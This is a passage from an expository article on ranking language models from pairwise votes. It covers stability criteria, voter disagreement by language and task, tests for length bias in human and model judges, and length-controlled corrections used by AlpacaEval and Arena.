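The mechanism chooses each user's next comparison based on their previous answers, so it can't run on votes that people have already cast. Haghtalab and colleagues instead built a simulation from LMArena's public data. From the real data they took the top 20 models, the 20 largest prompt categories, the Bradley–Terry ranking within each category, and each category's share of the comparisons. They then simulated users, each of whom belongs to a category and has a personal ranking drawn at random around that category's ranking. A setting called φ controls how far users stray from the category's ranking. Users in a category nearly agree at φ = 0.1, and their preferences are widely scattered at φ = 0.9.

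The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability condition for the top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and for the top five at φ = 0.5. It passed everywhere at φ = 0.9, since no large group of users agreed on anything. Both new methods passed at every k and every setting. The Bradley–Terry fit used every possible comparison from 100,000 simulated users, so lack of data doesn't explain its failures.

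Local stability counts how many users would rather have an outside model, regardless of how much they would gain from it, and the published rankings suggest that the gain was sometimes small. At φ = 0.1, Bradley–Terry put a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in sixth place. That preview ranks first in the two largest categories, which together hold 30% of the simulated users, so about 30% of users would have preferred it to any model in the top five. That share is above the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%) but below the limit for a top three. However, the second choice in one of those categories was the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley–Terry ranked first, and in the other it was a version of ChatGPT-4o, which it ranked second. These users lost very little compared with the 40% in population 1, who got their three worst models.

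The simulation also indicates how many votes each method needs to rank 20 models. In one run, the checkpoint method drew on 39,080 users with a median of 24 comparisons each, which implies at least 470,000 comparisons. The one-at-a-time method drew on 74,150 users with a median of 5, which implies at least 185,000. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, or about eight votes per user. A typical visitor probably casts far fewer, so the one-at-a-time method looks more practical.

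### How far real voters disagree

It is harder to establish whether Arena's actual voters form groups like the simulated ones. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models and found that 72% of them cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. Identical voters could produce this result by choosing partly at random, because a 64–36 split on every pair is enough to cancel 72% of the votes.

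Moondra and colleagues also fitted separate rankings to votes in different languages and on different tasks, and selected five. For 96% of votes, at least one of the five gave the actual winner a fairly high probability, while the overall ranking did so for only 21%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a ranking with wide gaps between models and its exact reverse would together pass that test on every vote. They also scored their rankings on the same votes they used to fit them. They acknowledge that without voter identities they can't separate differences between users from noise.

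*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) provides better evidence that language matters. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of models on which the majorities of different language groups disagree. For the five most disputed pairs, two language groups drawn at random, weighted by their number of votes, had opposing majorities 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking among people writing in languages other than English. These are the most extreme pairs, so a typical pair will show less conflict. A Polish speaker's vote may also reflect how well a model writes Polish rather than a difference in what people want, but the overall ranking misleads Polish speakers in either case.

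A site can also ask voters about themselves, as a project called HUMAINE did. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports how far a model's rank within a group of HUMAINE voters differed from its overall rank. The difference averaged 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Ranks would shift somewhat by chance however the votes were divided, but the larger figure for age suggests that older and younger people favour different models.

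### Separate rankings by task

The more familiar remedy is to publish several rankings. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes one published by Arena, a Bradley–Terry ranking of models on programming web applications. Arena added categories for expert-level prompts and for occupations in November 2025, and according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a redesigned overview page in September 2026 showed performance across categories in one place. Someone who wants a model for programming can look at the programming table. Category rankings are simple to understand and need no new statistical method.

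Separate rankings for each topic need many votes, though. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concerned SQL, the language for querying databases, so a stable SQL ranking would take around a million votes across all topics. Arena has since passed nine million votes on text, and at the same rate about 55,000 of them would concern SQL. Each vote compares two models, so the 427 models would average about 260 votes each, well short of the 1,000 that LMArena required for a place in the main table. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a ranking from 0.6% of the votes has margins of error about 13 times as wide. A margin of 5 points would become 65, which is wider than most of the gaps near the top.

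Frick and colleagues' method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, avoids dividing the votes. They take a small language model and replace its output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that gives each of 130 models a strength for the prompt being read. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts votes from these strengths, and training on up to 1.5 million Arena votes adjusts the network so that the predictions match how people voted. If the strengths were the same for every prompt, the result would be the ordinary leaderboard. Instead, they can vary by prompt, and votes on Python prompts can help the network estimate strengths for SQL, even if few people have voted on SQL.

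To rank models for a set of prompts, such as one company's chat history, the method predicts the win rates on each prompt and fits one set of Bradley–Terry strengths to them. In tests on Chinese and on mathematics, the ranking stabilized after 100 to 250 prompts, and nobody had to vote on them. The best version predicted 41,507 votes held back from training better than the ordinary leaderboard did, and its improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over guessing.

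Frick and colleagues also tested whether the differences between prompts are useful in practice. In January 2025, they entered a router on Arena that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. Their best router scored 1,389, against 1,364 for the best single model it could choose from. By the Elo formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. The best router's lead over the best single model was larger, at 51 points, when each system was judged by its lowest score in any category. So the ordinary ranking loses something by averaging over prompts, though the loss is modest for a typical prompt.

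A ranking tailored to a reader's prompts is more precise than a category ranking but harder to check, because the reader has to trust a neural network instead of counting votes. The method also adapts to the prompt rather than the person. If two people type "explain inflation", and one wants two sentences while the other wants two pages, they get the same ranking, based on what the average voter preferred. Category rankings have the same limitation.

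### When a site doesn't know its voters

Khalaf and colleagues' method requires known groups of users. It gives each model a probability, chosen to make the lowest win rate across the groups as high as possible. With Arena's voters grouped by language, the method divided the probability among four models, while a version that pooled all voters put it all on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On votes held back for testing, the method raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. But language was the only group label in the data, so the method could not help people who want brevity unless they happened to share a language.

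Haghtalab and colleagues' mechanism needs no labels, but it needs several votes from the same person. A site can link a person's votes without learning their name by attaching a random identifier to each session. It could then separate the two populations by checking whether people who choose an unpopular model once keep choosing it. The public Arena data have no voter identifiers, so outside researchers can't run this check. Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that each user has a fixed order of preference, but a real person may want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a contract. Votes from one session would therefore be easier to interpret if the prompts were similar.

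A site could also ask voters whether they wanted a short answer or a detailed one. This optional question would split the votes in two, which widens the margins of error by only about 40% if the halves are equal, compared with 13-fold for SQL. Some voters would skip it, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. But it would directly address the conflict between brevity and detail, which sorting by the prompt's category or language can't do.

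## Testing whether raters reward longer answers

A voter may pick the longer answer because they wanted detail or because it looks thorough. Only the second reason is a length bias, which the earlier formula represents as a bonus g for every hundred words, regardless of their content. The owner of a ranking can test for this bias in four ways, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What stays the same | What it leaves open |
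|---|---|---|
| Count how often the longer answer wins | The question | Whether the longer answers were better |
| Count again among pairs that people rated as ties | People's overall verdict | Whether people have the same bias |
| Compare an answer with a padded copy | The facts in the answer | Whether the padding made the answer clearer or more tedious |
| Compare answers of similar length | The length | How much readers gain from useful extra content |

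### How often the longer answer wins

Any site that stores its votes can run the first test. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) runs it on human votes from the chat application of Scale AI, a company that sells training data. The application occasionally shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. The users' median age was 31, about 89% had been to college, and most of their prompts were conversational. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

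That gap could arise because better models also write more. Scale AI therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for length, formatting and loading time. Users still favoured answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load. When Scale AI adjusted for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth place to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, because both wrote long answers. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish useful text from padding, so the two models may have fallen further than they should have.

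Model judges show the same pattern. *MT-Bench*, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, includes verdicts from both GPT-4 and human experts. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate in both sets of verdicts.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) removed the differences between models by having one small model write all the answers. It answered each of three creative writing prompts 100 times, and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging each pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as a draw. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. Saito and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove a bias, since the longer of two answers from the same model may be better.

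### Pairs that people rated as ties

A judge looks biased if it keeps picking the longer of two answers that people rated as equal. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested models that judge speech this way. They turned written conversations from Arena into audio and selected the ties in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every judge they tested favoured the longer answer (p < 0.01).

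A tie doesn't mean that the content was equally good, though. Suppose people give a bonus of g per hundred words and the judge gives a bonus of h. People will call a tie when the shorter answer's content is better by just enough to cancel the longer answer's bonus. For the judge, the longer answer is then ahead by

(h − g) × (extra length in hundreds of words).

The test shows whether a judge favors long answers more than people do, so it can't detect a bias they share. In this case there was also a difference in format, since the people read the answers and could skim them, while the judges had to listen.

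The bias seems to have done little damage to GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the models, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from people's votes. Manakul and colleagues give two reasons: ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias didn't favour particular models. The second reason applies to any ranking, because a bonus for length changes the order of two models only if one usually writes more than the other, as the Gemini models did on Showdown. However, a correlation of 0.90 can hide large changes at the top, as happened with the HELM Lite rankings. People's votes may also reward length, in which case both rankings could be wrong in the same way.

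Saito and colleagues compared judges with people on all kinds of pairs, using a public set of human preferences called HH-RLHF. Their measure of bias is

(judge's disagreement with people when people chose the shorter answer) − (its disagreement when they chose the longer one).

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 likes long answers more than people do.

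Some of that figure would appear even if GPT-4 and people liked length equally. Suppose two people judge the same 100 pairs and each choose the longer answer 62 times, but in 16 pairs only the first person chooses it and in another 16 only the second does. The second person then disagrees with 16 of the first person's 62 choices of a longer answer (26%) and 16 of the 38 choices of a shorter one (42%). That gives a "bias" of 0.16, although both like length equally. HH-RLHF has only one human verdict per pair, so Saito and colleagues couldn't calculate the same figure for two people and subtract it. GPT-4's preference for length probably exceeded people's by less than 0.33.

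### The same answer with padding

A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether the rater prefers the longer version. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, did this with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list, and the researchers inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

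Those judges are now obsolete, and the test was small and easy. Two failures in 23 are consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 28%. A judge that detects a whole list repeated may still miss ordinary wordiness.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested subtler padding on five newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. Each judge could choose either version or call a tie. Its score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

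| Judge | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each score can be as large as 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding, but the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no preference. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so a general preference for short answers doesn't explain why some judges didn't reward padding.

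Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict on a padded pair. This favors the padded answer, since the shorter one saves the reader some time by giving the same facts in a third of the words. A mildly negative score like Claude's may therefore reflect good judgment rather than a bias toward brevity.

The order and formatting of the answers are easy to get wrong in this test. In Soumik's study, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and the original analysis confused its position with its length. One of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges prefer conciseness, contradicts the corrected scores. Padding an answer also mustn't change its formatting. When Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text, four of the five strongly preferred Markdown. Two human annotators chose Markdown only 57% of the time on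 a sample of 30 pairs.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) designed a stricter test for current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with two answers meant to be equally correct but not equally clear. They padded the less clear answer in one version and the clearer answer in another. Both versions are necessary because a judge that penalizes padding would appear perfect if only the less clear answers were padded.

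Lukassen and colleagues also sent every original prompt twice, because a judge's verdict sometimes changes even when the prompt doesn't. If padding changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the effect of padding is 8 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this effect is above 5 points. Since their instructions tell the judge to ignore length, the test measures the bias that remains despite that instruction.

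Besides padding, they tested emotional tone, fake citations and the order of the answers. Across all these cues, the language-model judges from 2026 were less biased than typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. An owner still needs a result for the particular judge they use, since Soumik's five judges ranged from clearly favouring padding to slightly avoiding it.

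The results of a padding test depend on how the padding is written. Filler from one model may not resemble what other models write, and a second explanation of a difficult point can help a reader even if it adds no new facts. People should therefore rate a sample of the padded pairs too.

### Answers of similar length

The remaining approach is to compare answers that are about equally long. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a benchmark that does this, starting from a theory of why long answers win. They divide the quality a rater perceives into two parts:

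perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers qualities that needn't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues estimate with conditional entropy. Conditional entropy rises as a text becomes more varied and less predictable given the question, so repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but barely raises its entropy.

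The theory was tested by changing the instructions to GPT-4 and having it compare the new answers with its usual ones. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but lowered the win rate below 50%. Biased, illogical or offensive answers also lost, even when their information mass was about the same as usual. Asking for detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both.

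Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval questions at five different lengths. They matched each set of answers against GPT-4's usual answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, lengthening answers from 146 words to 708 corresponds to a gain of about 390 Elo points, although the same model wrote both sets. At 913 words, the information mass is higher still, but the win rate drops. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately for these answers, so the theory could explain almost any win rate. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the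 reader needs the information.

Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, keeps all five sets as reference answers. A 450-word answer, for example, is compared with the reference answer from the 400–600 word range. Hu and colleagues checked the results against the judgments of 25 people who work on language models in the tech industry. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three instructions, first against the usual reference answer and then against one of similar length.

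| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | People, similar length | Judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Against the usual reference, detailed answers scored 51 points higher than concise ones when people rated them and 50 points higher when the judge did. People also favoured detail at least as strongly as the judge did when Llama 3 70B or Qwen1.5 72B wrote the answers. This conflicts with Saito and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's ratings favour length more than people's do. The results may differ because the 25 specialists don't share the tastes of the HH-RLHF raters, or because the judge was a newer version of GPT-4. Either way, replacing a model judge with people won't necessarily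 make a ranking less favourable to long answers.

Using references of similar length cuts the gap between detailed and concise answers to about 26 points for people and 27 for the judge. Length may still explain some of the remaining gap. In the shortest range, 0 to 200 words, the reference answers average 146 words, so a 50-word answer would be compared with one nearly three times as long.

AdapAlpaca can also show how much of an apparent improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The largest version's answers grew from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained. The smallest version gained 4.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 3.2 on AdapAlpaca.

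But matching lengths also removes credit that a long answer may have earned. Suppose one model gives a drug dose in 100 words and another takes 300 because it adds a warning about a dangerous interaction. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference of matching length, so the second model gets no advantage for including the warning. The result measures how well a model uses a given number of words, rather than which answer a patient would be better off reading.

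### Why raters prefer length

The simplest explanation for why raters prefer longer answers is that they often contain more useful information. This fits the judges' strong preference for complete answers over truncated ones, and it explains why an answer pasted three times loses. It doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred elaboration that contained no new facts.

Another possibility is that raters who can't check the facts judge answers by visible effort instead. Scale AI's result on loading time is weak evidence for this. Users favoured the answer that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length, which it suggests may be because a delay makes a model seem to be thinking harder. But the slower model may really have worked harder on the question, and Scale AI acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

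The right length also depends on the question. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length varied among three writing tasks. It rose smoothly for a travel blog and an email to a professor, but for a comparison of smartphones the verdicts were erratic when the two answers were similar in length. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it marked them one at a time. In an example from Hu and colleagues that asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of nearly 600 words, while people chose a shorter one. A single value of g for a whole leaderboard averages over these cases, so it can be too large for some questions and too small for others.

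Saito and colleagues draw a useful contrast with research on discrimination, where a fair decision shouldn't depend on someone's race or gender. But a rater's decision should depend on verbosity, because unnecessary words make an answer worse. A good rater notices length and judges whether the question called for it.

### Whether preferred long answers are more accurate

A preference for longer answers can lead raters who can't check the facts to choose less truthful ones. The clearest evidence comes from model judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models told to use 100, 200 or 300 words argued about a question in front of a judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Their Elo ratings rose with the word count because the judge favoured long arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

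*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a related bias: models that judge answers about images favour the more informative answer, which is usually the longer one. In one benchmark, the more informative answer is the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and judges pick the right answer more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

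Suppose a judge is 65% accurate on the original mix and 53% accurate on the balanced one. These figures imply that it is right about 86% of the time when the more informative answer is correct, but only about 20% of the time when it isn't. Such a judge looks competent on an ordinary benchmark only because the more informative answer is usually correct there.

Testing a judge on pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is right exposes a preference for length. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes an extreme version, in which one response is only the correct answer and the other is a long, well-structured chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. It also includes pairs in which the long reasoning is correct and the short reasoning is wrong, so a judge can't pass by always choosing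 the shorter answer.

There is less evidence about human raters. Scale AI recorded which answers its users preferred but not which were correct. Hu and colleagues' raters chose the answer they thought addressed the question more accurately, which isn't the same as checking it against an answer key. An arena could fill this gap with little effort by mixing in some questions with known answers and counting how often voters choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

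### Telling bias from information

A preference for longer answers is a bias to the extent that it persists when the extra words add nothing, or makes raters choose a wrong answer over a correct one. The preference helps show which answer is better if it disappears when both answers have the same content, or if readers who have checked both still want the longer one.

Most raters will show some of each, and an owner can estimate the proportions by combining two of the tests. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two ordinary answers from a single model 75% of the time, and prefers padded copies 60% of the time when the average difference in length is the same. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these preferences are ln(75/25), or about 1.10, and ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Roughly 37% of the judge's preference for length then comes from the extra words alone, and the rest from what they contain. The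 estimate depends on the quality of the padding, and the owner should repeat it for each main type of question because the useful length varies so much.

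## Removing the effect of length from a ranking

If raters favour longer answers, the owner of a ranking can correct for it with length control. Unlike a comparison of length-matched answers, this method works on votes that people or judges have already cast. The regression that estimates each model's strength can also estimate how much a difference in length adds to the chance of winning. The owner then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the score each model would get if the compared answers were equally long.

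### Adding a length term

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on their strengths, a and b. Length control adds one term:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[a − b + g × d])),

where d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the bonus for each unit of extra length. The fit now estimates g along with the strengths. With d = 0, the chance of winning again depends only on a − b, but the strengths no longer include the advantage a model gets from writing more.

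The method works only because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from question to question. If B's answers were always exactly 400 words longer than A's, no calculation could separate the effect of length from the effect of better content. Suppose instead that B writes 200 more words than A on half the questions, where it wins 50% of the votes, and 600 more on the other half, where it wins 69%. Its log-odds of winning rise from 0 to 0.8 over those 400 words, so g is 0.2 per hundred words. If the answers were equally long, B's log-odds would be −0.4, and it would win 40% of the votes. The correction therefore turns B's lead of about 70 Elo points into a lead of about 70 for A.

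But B never wrote an answer as short as A's. The 40% figure assumes that the 200 unobserved words matter as much per word as the 400 that the regression could observe. On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, other pairs provide many comparisons at equal length, but these help only if length matters about equally for every model.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because the people whose judgments its designers had analysed also preferred longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the judge's preference for length more than human readers would probably have tolerated. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

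GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and a judge built on the same model gives the probability that the candidate's answer is better. Because every candidate faces the same baseline, the regression simplifies to

P(candidate beats baseline) = 1/(1 + exp(−[θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ])).

The terms stand for the model, the length and the instruction:

- θ is the candidate's general strength relative to the baseline.
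- φ is the bonus for length, d is the difference in length on this instruction, and s is the standard deviation of such differences.
- γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ how strongly that difficulty affects this candidate's result.

The tanh function limits the effect of extreme lengths. It equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so making a very long answer even longer adds almost no predicted benefit. The instruction term makes the other estimates more precise. If the baseline is unusually good at coding, for example, candidates will lose more coding questions whatever their length, and without γ that pattern would look like noise.

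To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the predicted probability over all 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself and a score of 30% becomes 70% when the candidate and the baseline are swapped. The fitted numbers also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even though the two were never compared directly.

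Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ once for each instruction, using all the models together, and then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. A new entry therefore can't change the scores of models already on the leaderboard, whereas it could change their mean win rates against all rivals. Separate fitting also gives each model its own bonus for length, which made manipulation possible.

### Asking for brevity or detail

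Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by changing how much the same models wrote. They prompted each model in three ways: with its usual prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The table lists the win rates in the order brief, usual, detailed. The last two columns convert the gap between brief and detailed answers into Elo points, because a gap of two percentage points is a much larger difference in Elo at a win rate of 3% than at 50%.

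| Model | Win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) | Gap in points | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 | 313 | 68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 | 125 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 | 186 | 107 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 | 201 | 116 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4, 9.2, 12.8 | 15.8, 19.3, 22.0 | 106 | 71 |
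| Alpaca 7B | 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 | 4.5, 5.9, 6.8 | 66 | 76 |

In the most striking case, GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one sentence added to the prompt. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the models, it reduced the normalised standard deviation over the three prompts from about 25% to 10%.

The correction looks less effective in the Elo columns, where it removed nearly all of Mixtral's gap and more than three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's, but less than half of the gap for the older GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Alpaca's gap grew slightly, though its win rates are so low that rounding alone could account for that. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, level with GPT-4's usual answers, so a developer could still move a model up the ranking with a one-line instruction.

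The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A model told to be brief may leave out something useful even when told not to, and a judge should then prefer the detailed answer regardless of length. Detailed answers also stayed well ahead of concise ones when Hu and colleagues compared answers against references of similar length. The remaining gap could equally mean that the regression underestimates the judge's bias. The prompt experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the instruction changes the content along with the length.

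### Agreement with human votes

A score that ignored the answers would also be insensitive to length, so Dubois and colleagues checked whether the corrected ranking agreed better with people. Its rank correlation with Arena, over 38 models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. By Spearman's formula, this means a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by about two after the correction, down from nearly four. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so there is some chance that the improvement came from the particular models in the sample.

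Arena did not yet correct its own ranking for length, so its voters' preference for long answers was part of the standard. Correcting the GPT-4 judge's ranking for length probably brought it closer to Arena's because the judge had rewarded length far more than Arena's voters did. The 0.98 correlation is therefore good evidence that the correction removed some of the judge's preference that people didn't share, but it is not evidence that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

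The correction also changed some models' ranks substantially. On the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers only 56% as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. One of the leading open models, a version of Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places. Proprietary models generally rose, and the biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias. The same pattern would appear if RLHF had made those models wordier without anyone trying to raise their AlpacaEval scores.

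Other people had proposed simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Another, the length-balanced win rate, averages the candidate's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on instructions where its answer was shorter.

| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation across prompts | Gain from cutting off weak answers |
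|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced win rate | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Dividing by length works fairly well, and better than the regression in the last column. But the result is hard to interpret as a win rate, because a model compared with itself may not score 50%. The length-balanced version has a worse problem, because if a model writes more than the baseline on only ten instructions, those ten determine half of its score.

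### Cutting off weak answers

The last column of that table comes from a trick that a developer could use against any length correction. Suppose a developer keeps a model's 40 best answers and cuts the other 765 down to a few characters. If the complete answers win 90% of the time and the fragments never win, the uncorrected win rate is about 4.5%. But almost all the losses come from extremely short answers. A regression that estimates a separate length bonus for this model can therefore attribute those losses to length, and estimate that the model would win close to 90% of the time if it wrote as much as the baseline.

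Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. They truncated every answer except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, and the plain regression raised it to 25.9%. They then added regularisation, a penalty in the fitting that grows with the size of φ. Because the penalty discourages a large length bonus, the fit first attributes poor results to the model's general weakness and uses length only to explain the remainder. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%. The penalty is weak enough that they saw no effect on unmanipulated models.

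Even without the penalty, cutting some answers short gave GPT-4 a lower score than its complete answers would have. The shortened set scored 25.9%, and the lowest corrected win rate that the paper lists for a GPT-4 version with its usual prompt is 30.2%. A developer who chose more carefully which answers to cut might find a mixture that scores higher than the complete answers. The penalty limits the problem without removing it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the uncorrected score, so the experiment matters mainly to someone designing a correction.

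### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied the same idea to human votes in 2024, after users asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. The style-control regression includes each answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

Each feature compares the two answers in proportion to their combined total:

(A's count − B's count)/(A's count + B's count).

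Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. An answer twice as long as the other always gets about 0.33, whether the two have 40 and 20 tokens or 4,000 and 2,000. AlpacaEval's version starts from the absolute difference, so it would treat the 40- and 20-token answers as nearly equal in length.

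LMSYS then normalises each feature and fits one coefficient to it across all models. With all four features in the regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249. LMSYS doesn't define "normalise", but the usual meaning is to divide by the standard deviation, and LMSYS compares the coefficients with one another, which makes sense only if the features are on a common scale. On that reading, if two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer than the other on this measure, it wins with probability

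1/(1 + exp(−0.249)) ≈ 0.56.

Multiplying 0.249 by 400/ln 10 gives about 43 Elo points. An increase of one standard deviation would be worth only about five points for lists, four for headers, and three for bold text.

These small figures for formatting depend on length being in the regression too.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
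| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. Anything that correlates with length but isn't in the regression, including the quality of the content, can inflate the length coefficient in the same way.

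Models can share a rank in the next table. Grok-2-mini, a smaller version of xAI's Grok-2, was one of five models tied for sixth place before the correction.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

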